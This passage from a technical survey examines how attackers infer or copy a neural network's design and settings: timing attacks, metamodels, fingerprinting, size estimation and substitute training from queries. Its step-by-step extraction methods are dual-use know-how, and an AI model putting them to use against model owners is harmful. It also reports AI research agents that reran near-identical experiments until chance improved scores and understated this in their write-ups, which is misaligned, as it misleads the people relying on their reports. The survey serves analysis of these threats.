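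To test the formulas, Li and colleagues left one case out of the fitting, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. For this model, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. The researchers trained 120 models of this size with different settings, and the loss at the predicted settings was within 0.09% of the best they found.

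The formulas are public, so an attacker can use them for free. A full grid of 64 settings for a model as large as Llama 3 would cost about $5.4 billion. For the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used, the formulas replace that grid with one guess, a learning rate of about 0.0001 and a batch of about 19 million tokens. That guess is a long extrapolation, because the test model was 400 times smaller.

The attacker would not need the exact architecture. Li and colleagues varied the shape of a 430-million-parameter model, from 8 to 14 layers and from narrow to wide, and the best settings stayed within a factor of two. This helps someone who wants to train a good substitute, but it also means that leaked settings would reveal almost nothing about the model's shape.

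The formulas give the settings a company should have used, which may differ from those it did use. The loss hardly changes near the optimum, so a developer can miss the best settings by some distance without noticing much. Four earlier formulas, including ones from OpenAI and DeepSeek, give different settings for the 1-billion-parameter test, and the worst of them leads to a loss only 0.95% above the best. A company could have followed any of these four or the one from Li and colleagues. It could also have chosen its own values for the many settings that Li and colleagues held fixed, such as the optimiser and the strength of regularisation.

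Li and colleagues describe a theoretical method called μP, which changes how a network's starting weights and attention are set up so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow model still works on a wide one. They note that it gives no guidance on batch size or on what to do when the data changes.

Other researchers extrapolate the loss itself. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) fits the constants of a formula for predicting loss on models with 1 to 60 million parameters. It finds that the data, the context length and how text is split into tokens all strongly affect the constants, so an outsider who doesn't know these details of the target can't simply reuse constants fitted for another model. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) trains a model on logs of past training runs to predict the loss for a given configuration, including a poor one. That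 is closer to what a thief would want, since the victim may not have tuned its model well. But so many configurations lead to almost the same loss that knowing the target's loss would still leave a long list of candidates.

### A search used for stealing

Duddu and colleagues used architecture search as an attack. They first estimated the target's number of layers from its response time, then used a controller like Zoph and Le's to search for a substitute with that many layers.

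A network has to finish one layer before it starts the next, so deeper networks generally take longer to answer. The attacker rents or buys the same kind of processor the target runs on, times 100 networks of known depth on it, and fits a statistical model to the results. The attacker then uses the model to estimate the target's depth from its average response time. Every timed query measures the same quantity, so the number of queries does not grow with the size of the network.

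Running time is an imperfect guide to depth because wide layers are slow too. In the paper's sample timings, one version of the 16-layer VGG took 0.86 seconds, while two versions of the 19-layer VGG took 0.76 and 0.55 seconds. The better of the two statistical models had a mean squared error of 3.77, so it was typically off by nearly two layers.

Duddu and colleagues report the correct depth for all three target networks, which they obtained by rounding every estimate up. The true depths were 9, 11 and 13. One model estimated 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8, and the other 8.1, 10.02 and 12.6. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have made three of these six estimates wrong. Three targets are too few to rule out that rounding up worked by luck.

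The timings also came from a processor under the researchers' control, with a clock that excluded time spent on other programs. A cloud customer's timings would also include network delays. Duddu and colleagues suggest estimating and subtracting these delays, but did not try it.

With the depth fixed, the controller chose each layer's filter width (3 or 5 pixels) and number of filters (32, 64 or 128), which gave six options per layer. The last layer was always an averaging step, which left 8, 10 or 12 convolutional layers to design. The controller tried 50 designs per target and trained each for 20 passes on CIFAR-10 images, using the target's predictions as labels.

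| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and pooling layers in the target | 6 + 3 | 7 + 4 | 9 + 4 |
| Convolutional layers in the substitute | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Designs in the search space | 6⁸ ≈ 1.7 million | 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million | 6¹² ≈ 2.2 billion |
| Designs tried | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Target's accuracy | 88.03% | 89.26% | 90.19% |
| Substitute's accuracy | 86.06% | 85.65% | 85.30% |
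| Target's parameters | 309,290 | 595,242 | 1,334,442 |
| Substitute's parameters | 535,114 | 639,978 | 889,834 |

This is a cheap way to get a working classifier. Fifty designs would cost about $105 at 0.7 GPU-hours each, the estimate for NAS-Bench-101. However, the loss of accuracy grows with the target's depth, from 2.0 to 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points. This may be because the deepest target had the largest search space but the same 50 attempts, though it is hard to be sure with only three targets.

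The timing's contribution is unclear because Duddu and colleagues did not run the search with a wrong depth or with none, or compare the controller with 50 random designs. Knowing the depth removes little of the space when the target is deep. An attacker who allows for every depth up to 12 convolutional layers has about 2.6 billion designs to consider. Learning that the depth is 12 removes only a sixth of them, while learning that it is 8 would leave 1.7 million.

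The claim that the attack needs a constant number of queries applies only to the timing step. To train the substitute, the attacker needs the target's prediction for each training image, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The attacker also has to find suitable images. Duddu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the kind of data the target learned from and can reconstruct the training set with other published attacks.

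Duddu and colleagues don't report fidelity, the share of test images on which the target and substitute agree. The accuracies imply only that this share is at least 74% in the first case and 75% in the other two.

The substitutes differ in design from the originals. The first target has pairs of layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, all 3 pixels wide, and a pooling step after each pair. Its substitute has no such pooling steps, mixes two filter widths, and has layers with 64, 32, 128, 64, 128, 64, 32 and 128 filters, in that order. The search could not have found any of the three originals, even by training every design in its space (2.2 billion for the third target). All three contain pooling layers, which the search space left out, and two have layers with 256 filters, twice the maximum allowed.

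A wider search space would fix that problem, but the controller's reward would still measure how good a design is, not how closely it matches the hidden one. Zoph and Le's 15-layer network shows how little the score can depend on the wiring. When they added every possible shortcut between its layers, the test error rose from 5.50% to 5.56%, or six more mistakes in 10,000 images. An attacker could not tell those two networks apart by accuracy, though one has far more connections. Removing all the shortcuts raised the error to 7.97%, so the score does show that shortcuts of some kind help.

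Guided search relies on this insensitivity, because evolution would make no progress unless changing one connection in a good network gave another fairly good network. But it also means that architectures similar to the target score about as well as the target does. Rewarding agreement with the target's predictions instead of accuracy would help somewhat to tell them apart, but random variation in training limits that agreement, as it did for Jagielski and colleagues' clothing classifiers.

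### AI agents as searchers

The controllers described so far use no information about neural networks except the scores they receive. An AI agent built on a language model can draw on the research literature, explain why an experiment failed, and change the search space as well as search it. The tests below measure skills that an attacker would need, though none of them involves stealing a model.

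*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently AI models choose experiments. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as pre-training a language model or selecting data for it. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes and executes the code. Each run is limited to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four human experts also worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task is the standard.

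Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Cutting computing by a factor of 2.3 matters little to an attacker, since a single extra layer can enlarge the search space far more than that. The saving in labour is much larger. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run with a human expert cost $9,123. Nearly all the difference is the expert's time, since 40 GPU-hours cost only $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. Someone with no training in machine learning could now buy competent search for a few hundred dollars.

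A searcher who can predict a result does not have to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to forecast the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess that repeats the last score and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. Forecasts like these could let an architecture search discard weak candidates before training them.

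Each task comes with a quick and reliable score, which helps the agents. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Copying a model's behaviour is easier than recovering its architecture, because an attacker with query access can measure how closely a copy agrees with the target but has no such score for a guess at the architecture.

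Jaffe and Sherburn also found the models worse than experts at judging whether a difference between two results is real. The strongest humans first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. An attacker needs this kind of check to tell the target's design from a near copy.

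Most of the submissions combined or adapted known methods. None of the 540 that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions. Recombination may well be enough for stealing a network, since companies also build most networks from published parts. It would fail against a network whose advantage comes from something its owner invented and kept secret.

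*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test close to this case. The research group Epoch AI chose SDPO, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and looked for AI models that had never seen the paper describing it. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 the same starting point and 3,000 GPU-hours each, and asked them to invent a technique to improve on a strong baseline.

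Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 rediscovered SDPO or found anything as good. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and understated or omitted this in their write-ups. An attacker who relied on such an agent would have to check its claims, which takes some of the expertise the agent was supposed to replace.

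*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also from 2026, supports the same conclusion. Its agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, partly because they were poor at abandoning approaches that weren't working.

The agents in Epoch AI's test had an easier task than a thief in one way, because any technique that matched SDPO's gain would have counted as a success, even if it didn't resemble SDPO. But a thief can query the target, and the agents could not query a model trained with SDPO.

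Owen and Bye also describe two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method from memory and got the highest score of all, though still below the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments turned out badly. A thief who reached the target's true design could easily make the same mistake of rejecting it because of poor early scores.

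## Inferring the design from the model's answers

An attacker can also try to predict a network's design from its answers instead of searching for it. Two networks with different designs tend to give slightly different scores for the same image, even when both classify it correctly. Oh and colleagues measured how much of the design those differences reveal.

### A classifier of classifiers

Their method trains a *metamodel*, a network that takes another network's answers as input and predicts its design and training. It has four steps:

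1. Train a large collection of networks with varied designs.
2. Send the same 100 images to each network and record the answers. With ten scores per image, each network is now represented by a list of 1,000 numbers.
3. Train the metamodel to predict a network's attributes from its list.
4. Send the 100 images to the target and feed its answers to the metamodel.

Oh and colleagues started with 10,000 digit classifiers and kept the 8,582 that reached 98% accuracy. They grouped some that differed only in their random seeds into ensembles, which brought the total to 11,282. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of these and used another 1,000 as unknown targets. The metamodel has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 12 separate outputs, one for each attribute.

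In the simplest version, the 100 images are ordinary handwritten digits. In a stronger version, a program also adjusts the pixels so that the answers reveal more. The program needs access to the internals of the attacker's own networks, but only black-box access to the target. The crafted images do not look like digits, so a provider could notice them more easily.

| Attribute | Chance | Ordinary images, all scores | Crafted images, all scores | Ordinary images, top label only |
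|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 25.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 31.2% |
| Dropout | 50.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 56.9% |
| Pooling | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% | 58.8% |
| Filter size | 50.0% | 84.6% | 97.7% | 49.9% |
| Number of convolutional layers | 33.3% | 67.1% | 80.3% | 38.9% |
| Number of fully connected layers | 33.3% | 77.3% | 80.2% | 33.7% |
| Number of parameters | 12.5% | 41.7% | 45.2% | 19.6% |
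| Single network or ensemble | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.2% | 50.0% |
| Optimisation algorithm | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 36.1% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% | 35.3% |
| Amount of training data | 33.3% | 73.8% | 84.8% | 33.3% |
| Which part of the training data | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| **Average** | **34.9%** | **73.4%** | **80.1%** | **39.5%** |

Some of the metamodel's best predictions are about training settings that play no part in the finished network's calculation. For example, it detects dropout about 95% of the time. Training hyperparameters therefore leave traces in the network's answers, though batch size leaves only a faint one.

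To rebuild the network, an attacker needs all the attributes at once. If the errors are independent, a metamodel using crafted queries correctly predicts the activation function, dropout, pooling, filter size and both layer counts together about 53% of the time. A random guess would succeed once in 288 tries. The metamodel's mistakes are usually between neighbouring values, such as two layers and three, so its next-ranked guesses are a good place to start a brute-force search.

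However, the list of attributes doesn't include the number of filters in each layer. In Yan and colleagues' count of possible designs, that choice alone multiplies the options for every layer by 32.

### When the service returns only a label

With only the top label for each ordinary image, average accuracy at inferring the design is 39.5%, barely above chance. All the classifiers are at least 98% accurate, so they give almost identical labels to 100 ordinary digits. The runner-up digit is far more informative, and a full ranking of the ten digits, without scores, raises the average to 69.7%.

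In the first version of the paper, Oh and colleagues gave a higher figure for labels, 54.4%, and described it as the result for the top label. In the final version, they attribute it to the *least* likely digit, which an ordinary service would not return. They still conclude in the discussion that 100 single labels reveal a great deal, which is true only when the labels are the least likely digits.

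Crafted images partly make up for the missing scores. For each attribute, Oh and colleagues optimised one image so that the label a network gives it indicates the attribute's value. Most networks with pooling layers label the pooling image "1" and most without them label it "0", which identifies pooling correctly 94.8% of the time. The average accuracy across all 12 images is 52.7%. They work well for pooling and filter size, which affect how a network handles shapes, and much less well for most other attributes.

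### Targets unlike the examples

Oh and colleagues also tested targets that differed from every network in the metamodel's training set. They rescaled the results so that 100% means the usual accuracy and 0% means chance. With crafted queries, a metamodel trained only on networks with two or three convolutional layers scored 92% on networks with four. It scored 80.7% when the target also had more fully connected layers than any network in the training set. Another metamodel scored 70% when both the optimisation algorithm and the batch size were new.

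These scores leave out the new attributes themselves. A metamodel trained only on networks with two or three layers cannot predict four layers, so an attacker using it would always get the depth of a four-layer network wrong.

Accuracy drops much more when the target model was trained on unfamiliar data. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Oh and colleagues' metamodel on classifiers of cartoons. It correctly predicted about 80% of the attributes of other cartoon classifiers, but only about 40% for classifiers of photographs or sketches of the same kinds of object, where chance was 39.8%. This seriously limits the method, because outsiders rarely have a company's training data.

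DREAM, the method that Li, Yu and colleagues propose instead, learns from classifiers trained on different kinds of image. One network, the generator, compresses each classifier's answers into a set of features. Other networks, the discriminators, are trained to identify from those features which kind of image the classifier was trained on. The generator is trained until the discriminators can no longer identify the kind of image, in the hope that the features then reflect the classifier's design and not its training data.

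In seven tests on unfamiliar kinds of image, DREAM correctly predicted 48% to 57% of the attributes, compared with 43% to 50% for Oh and colleagues' approach. This improvement is not enough to identify a design. If we again assume independent errors, DREAM would get all seven architecture attributes of a photograph classifier right about 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.17% for guessing.

A partly correct guess may still help an attacker who trains a substitute. Li, Yu and colleagues stole a digit classifier that was 86.4% accurate, trying three architectures for the substitute. It reached 62.8% accuracy with the inferred architecture, 45.9% with a random one and 68.5% with the target's own. This is a single comparison, though, and the target was much less accurate than an ordinary digit classifier.

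### Calculating the regularisation strength

Wang and Gong calculate the regularisation strength λ, which is not among Oh and colleagues' 12 attributes. They work from the trained weights and need no example networks.

Training minimises loss(*w*) + λ · *R*(*w*), and at a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇loss(*w*) + λ · ∇*R*(*w*) = 0.

An attacker who can work out both gradients has only one unknown, λ. Each weight supplies one equation, so there are usually far more equations than necessary. They will not agree perfectly if training stopped slightly short of the minimum, so Wang and Gong take the value that fits them best by least squares:

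λ = −(**a** · **b**) / (**a** · **a**), where **a** = ∇*R*(*w*) and **b** = ∇loss(*w*).

Ridge regression with a single weight shows how this works. The model predicts *y* as *w* times *x*, and training minimises

Σ(*y*ᵢ − *wx*ᵢ)² + λ*w*².

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for λ gives

λ = Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / *w* − Σ*x*ᵢ².

Suppose the training data are the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). They lie on a line with a slope of 2, but the penalty lowers the weight, so the trained model has *w* = 1.75. The sum of *xy* is 28 and the sum of *x*² is 14, so λ = 28/1.75 − 14 = 2.

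If training had stopped at a weight of 1.74, the estimate of λ would have been 2.09, so an error of less than 1% in the weight would have caused an error of nearly 5% in λ. Wang and Gong prove that the method recovers λ exactly at a minimum, and that near a minimum the error in λ grows in proportion to the error in the weights.

The tests ran on a laptop and covered values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. For regression models, the estimates of λ were off by less than 0.01%. The method also worked on small three-layer neural networks.

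However, the attacker must already know a lot. Without the training data, they don't know the 28 and the 14 in the example. They also need the exact form of the loss and the penalty, and the weights, although Wang and Gong show that weights stolen through queries are accurate enough for simple models. A customer who uploaded the data to a training service may have all of this, but someone attacking a company's private network usually won't. The method recovers only settings that appear in the formula, so it can't recover the batch size or the architecture.

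Developers often stop training large networks well before the loss reaches a minimum, and the equations then hold only roughly.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Duddu and Rao (2019), in *AIRAVATA*, put different attacks on a common scale by treating each one as a reduction in the attacker's uncertainty about the target. The standard measure is mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))].

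Here *X* is what the attacker wants to know and *Y* is what the attack reveals. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

Duddu and Rao link five attacks to six attributes in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item's probability depends on the items that point to it. They call the attacker's knowledge "high" if an attack recovers all six attributes, "medium" for three to five, and "low" for fewer. For an attacker with only remote access, using a metamodel alone gives an 80% probability of medium knowledge. Also training a substitute on the target's answers gives a 74% probability of high knowledge. Adding a timing attack doesn't change this result, because timing reveals only the depth, which the metamodel already infers.

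Duddu and Rao derived these percentages from a table of the 32 possible combinations of attacks, which records only whether each combination can recover an attribute, not how often it does. An attack that is right 60% of the time therefore counts the same as one that is always right. The table also lists metamodels as able to find the number of parameters in each layer, although Oh and colleagues predicted only the total.

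Oh and colleagues' measured accuracies allow a firmer estimate. If an attribute has *K* equally likely values and the metamodel is right with probability *p*, the answers contain at least

log₂ *K* − *h*(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(*K* − 1) bits,

where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The 288 basic architectures represent 8.2 bits of uncertainty. Crafted images with full scores remove at least 5.2 of them, leaving the attacker about as uncertain as if there were eight equally likely designs. For ordinary images with top labels only, the same formula guarantees just 0.06 bits.

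### Recognising a known network

Oh and colleagues found it too expensive to train thousands of large image classifiers, so for photographs they used 19 existing ones from five published families, including VGG and ResNet. They trained a metamodel on 14 of these networks and held back one from each family for testing. Using the held-back networks' answers to 100 images, the metamodel identified their families 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With 1,000 images, accuracy rose to 94.8%.

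*Fingerprinting* identifies a known network or its family from its answers. It can reveal much more than a metamodel does, because the details of a published network are already available.

Many developers take a public network, keep the layers that extract features from an image, and train only new final layers for their own task. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) shows how to identify the public network from top labels alone. For each network on a list of candidates, the attacker crafts an image that produces nearly the same features in that network as an ordinary image. A target that contains the candidate's layers should give both images the same label, while other networks often will not. A match gives the attacker the architecture of those layers and, if the developer left them unchanged, their weights.

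Language models are easier to fingerprint than digit classifiers because their answers vary more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that the tool LLMmap uses eight fixed questions to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) instead trains a program to pick the most revealing questions from a pool of 50, and rewards it for using few of them.

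One-word answers can be enough to identify a model's family. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give each possible one-token answer to the same prompts. Among 165 models available through the reseller OpenRouter, this method assigned 59.5% to the correct family, against 18.4% by chance. It can also check whether a service is running the model it advertises. With the full set of prompts, it wrongly accepts 7.3% of substitutes and wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models. One flagship model sold under a proprietary brand was indistinguishable from a version of Qwen, whose weights are public, so a customer who discovers the match can download the design.

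Fingerprints survive some changes to a model. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could still distinguish distilled models, and even different lightly adapted versions of the same base model, though less reliably after they altered the wording of the text.

A model's answers also reveal information about the equipment running it. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) identified a model's software and type of hardware from small numerical differences that affect its text. An attacker could use this to prepare a timing attack like that of Duddu and colleagues, which requires the same processor as the target.

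*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) represents each model as a point calculated from its responses, classifies the points, and proves how the error depends on the number of queries. But an attacker can't identify a private design that is missing from the list of candidates, however many queries they make. At best, they learn which published network it resembles.

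### Estimating the size of a language model

An attacker can at least estimate how many parameters an unknown language model has. Li does this by testing how many obscure facts the model can recall. Facts such as the year a museum opened can't be deduced, so the model has to store them, and earlier research suggests that each parameter holds about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge.

Li asked public models 1,400 factual questions and fitted a line relating the share of correct answers to the logarithm of the model's size. The fit used 93 models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. When Li left each model out in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 86% were within a factor of three. For a new model, the 90% range is about a factor of three in either direction, so a model estimated at 400 billion parameters could have anywhere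 from 130 billion to 1.2 trillion. Models that refuse many questions will seem smaller than they are.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests models on famous texts instead of obscure facts. Almost every large model has seen these texts in training, so how accurately a model continues them gives a conservative lower bound on its size.

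*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also estimates depth. Its attack, NightVision, first estimates the model's width from the probabilities of its output tokens, then estimates depth and parameter count from that width and the time the model takes to produce its first token. In tests on 32 open models, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with more than 3 billion parameters, even with an accurate width. An error of that size could put a 100-layer model at 47 or 153 layers. The attack also needs more than 200 billion tokens, nearly all of them to find the width. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000.

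### The cost of the examples

Training all 10,000 digit classifiers, which have between five and nine layers each, took 40 GPU-days. Duddu and colleagues mistook this for the compute needed to find one seven-layer network, although their own section on related work correctly links it to the training of 10,000 models. An attacker does this training once and can then analyse any number of other digit classifiers with 100 queries each. Duddu and colleagues also write that the search requires prior knowledge of the number of layers, but the metamodel predicts that number.

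At $3 per GPU-hour, 40 GPU-days cost $2,880. Ten thousand examples would cost $1.44 million at the 2 GPU-days each that Yan and colleagues assume for large image classifiers. That is a lot for a thief but tiny compared with the $780 trillion needed to try every design in their VGG-16 grid. A metamodel handles a large search space much better than brute force because it learns about each attribute separately and doesn't need an example of every combination.

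But it does not reduce the price of each example. At the same $3 per GPU-hour, training ten thousand language models the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 would cost about $925 billion. Using fewer examples would cost less but would also reduce accuracy, which was still rising when Oh and colleagues reached 5,000. Training smaller models of the same designs would also be cheaper, but Oh and colleagues never tested a metamodel on targets far larger than its examples.

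The research on language models relies on public models because they are already trained. However, Li had only 93 for calibration, and they differ in data, size, design and training all at once. They are enough to recognise a family or make a rough estimate of size, but not to learn how one extra layer changes the answers, because hardly any two public models differ only in that. For a large network with an unpublished design, the answers can therefore shorten the list of candidates, but the attacker would still have to train the ones that remain.

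## Training a substitute from queries instead of finding the original design

An attacker who only wants to copy the target's behaviour can pick one architecture that suits the task and train it on the target's outputs, without a list of candidate designs. The effort this takes doesn't depend on how many designs the target could have had.

### The attack step by step

Against an image classifier, the attack has five steps:

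1. Choose inputs. The attacker collects or generates images, ideally of the kinds of object that the target classifies.
2. Collect answers. The attacker sends each image to the target and records the label or scores.
3. Pick an architecture. Any network with enough capacity for the task will do, and it is often a public one that has already learned from other photographs.
4. Train the network on the recorded answers.
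5. Measure the result on images held back from training.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of scores,

−(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₖ *f*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) log *g*ₖ(*x*ᵢ),

where *f*ₖ(*x*) is the target's score for class *k* and *g*ₖ(*x*) is the substitute's. With full scores, the loss is lowest when the substitute reproduces them, for example 0.84 for "7", 0.11 for "1" and 0.04 for "9". With labels only, *f* counts as 1 for the label and 0 for every other class, so training pushes the substitute towards complete certainty in "7".

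An attacker training a substitute usually responds to a poor score by gathering more or better images, rather than by choosing another design as in the brute-force loop that Yan and colleagues describe. Many attackers repeat the querying and training several times, using the half-trained substitute to choose the next images to send. Large distillation campaigns against language models follow the same procedure with text.

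### From 2,225 parameters to a $30 copy

Tramèr and colleagues attacked online prediction services in 2016. The services returned precise confidence scores along with their labels, as *Navigating the Deep* (2025) notes. According to *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the attacks recovered simple models exactly and approximated shallow neural networks. The attacker already knew the network's architecture and training settings, and queried random points in the input space, then points close to the boundary where the substitute's answer switches from one class to another.

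In *PRADA*, a paper that proposes new attacks and a way to detect them, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) report that the largest network in those tests had 2,225 parameters. They repeated the 2016 attack on a digit classifier with 486,011 parameters. Their measure of agreement is close to fidelity but gives every class equal weight. After 102,400 queries, the substitute scored 6.3% on real digits, where random guessing would give about 10%. On random noise, however, it agreed with the target better than any other substitute they tested. It had learned the target's behaviour in the region the queries covered, which contained no digits.

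Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, needed only labels. They wanted a substitute on which to craft adversarial images, so its accuracy mattered less to them than the position of the boundaries between classes. They had tried querying with random noise and found that the substitute learned nothing. Instead they began with a small set of realistic images, such as ten of each digit, and made new ones with the rule

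new image = *x* + λ · sign(∂*g*ᵧ(*x*)/∂*x*).

Here *y* is the target's label for image *x*, and *g*ᵧ is the substitute's score for that label. The rule calculates how that score changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel up or down by a fixed step λ. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 become 6,400 after six rounds.

Papernot and colleagues trained classifiers using services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google, then attacked them through the ordinary customer interface, using substitutes trained on the classifiers' answers to queries. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The substitutes for the Amazon and Google classifiers were logistic regression models, which are far simpler than neural networks. When Juuti and colleagues extended the attack to about 100,000 queries, the substitute agreed with a digit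 classifier 95.1% of the time, but with a traffic sign classifier only 16.9% of the time.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes an attempt to copy the function of complex image classifiers. The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or training data, or even what its classes mean, but sends it ordinary photographs from an unrelated collection and trains a substitute on the scores that come back. The photographs may show nothing the target was trained to recognise, but a bird classifier still gives each one a mixture of scores for its bird species, and the substitute can learn from that mixture. The paper reports that this works even when the substitute has a different architecture, and that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could be made for as little as $30. On the same kind of target, the 2016 method did no better than chance.

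The attack is still a standard test. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs all its experiments on two attacks, Knockoff Nets and one derived directly from the 2016 method.

### A substitute that fits the data

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) systematically tested which of the attacker's choices matter. They trained three target models on CIFAR-10 and attacked each in 180 ways, combining three substitute architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets and four methods of choosing images. The targets returned only labels. The budgets ranged from 1,000 to 45,000 queries, all fewer than the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set.

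The three targets were SimpleNet, with about 5 million parameters, and two ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million each, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet. The substitutes were a SimpleNet trained from scratch and a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, both pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives each substitute's fidelity to the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, using randomly chosen images. "Original" means images from CIFAR-10 itself. CINIC-10 is another dataset with the same ten classes, and an image generator made the last set.

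| Queries | SimpleNet, original | ResNet-34, original | ResNet-18, original | ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | ResNet-18, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.01% | 78.74% | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 5,000 | 73.64% | 87.24% | 88.54% | 82.24% | 69.52% |
| 10,000 | 81.05% | 90.51% | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
| 20,000 | 86.55% | 92.39% | 92.40% | 87.52% | 76.19% |
| 45,000 | 91.41% | 93.50% | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

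Substitutes with the same architecture as the target did not consistently perform best. When the target was ResNet-34, the ResNet-34 substitute trailed the smaller ResNet-18 up to 10,000 queries, matched it at 20,000 and led by a tenth of a point at 45,000. When the target was SimpleNet, the SimpleNet substitute was the worst of the three at every query budget.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the substitute's architecture should suit the attacker's data rather than match the target's. A company may have chosen a much larger network than its task requires, and an attacker gains nothing by copying the excess. The substitute learns only from the images the attacker has labelled, and a thousand are too few to make good use of a large network's capacity, so a smaller network does better. With more images, or more varied ones, the larger network catches up. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest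 checking an architecture by training it on the same task with true labels, which an attacker who has a labelled public dataset can do without querying the target.

SimpleNet was the only substitute not pretrained on ImageNet, which probably explains most of its 31-point deficit at 1,000 queries. Comparing the two ResNets is a fairer test of architecture, and for this target they were never more than four points apart, whichever images the attacker used. This is good evidence that an attacker can ignore the target's architecture, but weaker evidence for a precise rule about matching model size to data.

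A substitute with too little capacity cannot approximate the original network. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* describes earlier experiments in which simple text classifiers could not learn to approximate deep networks.

Pretraining on ImageNet also made some substitutes more accurate than their targets. Trained on 45,000 original images labelled by its target, the ResNet-34 substitute classified 96.67% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.61% for the target. A ResNet-18 substitute was more accurate than its target, SimpleNet, after 10,000 queries. An attacker could therefore sell a rival service that is better than the owner's.

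The choice of images affected fidelity much more than the choice of architecture. At 45,000 queries, switching from original images to CINIC-10 lowered fidelity by about four points, and switching to generated images lowered it by 16. Substitutes trained on 1,000 original images had higher fidelity than those trained on 45,000 generated ones.

An attacker who tests the substitute only on held-back images may not notice this problem. The substitute trained on 45,000 generated images agreed with the target on 92.94% of held-back generated images but only 77.28% of real test images. With CINIC-10, agreement was lower on held-back images (77.88%) than on the real test images (89.64%). Oliynyk and colleagues infer that attackers should prefer images harder than the original ones to easier images. But their harder images were real photographs and their easier ones were synthetic, so realism could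 explain the result just as well.

### Copying the target's settings and layers

A substitute also needs training hyperparameters. Juuti and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data: a fixed rule of thumb, the target's own values, and a search.

The search starts from 100 labelled digits and tries 30 combinations. The first 15 use extreme or random values. For the other 15, the search uses a statistical model of the earlier results to pick the most promising values. It scores each combination with five-fold cross-validation, which takes 150 short training runs in total, each on 80 images.

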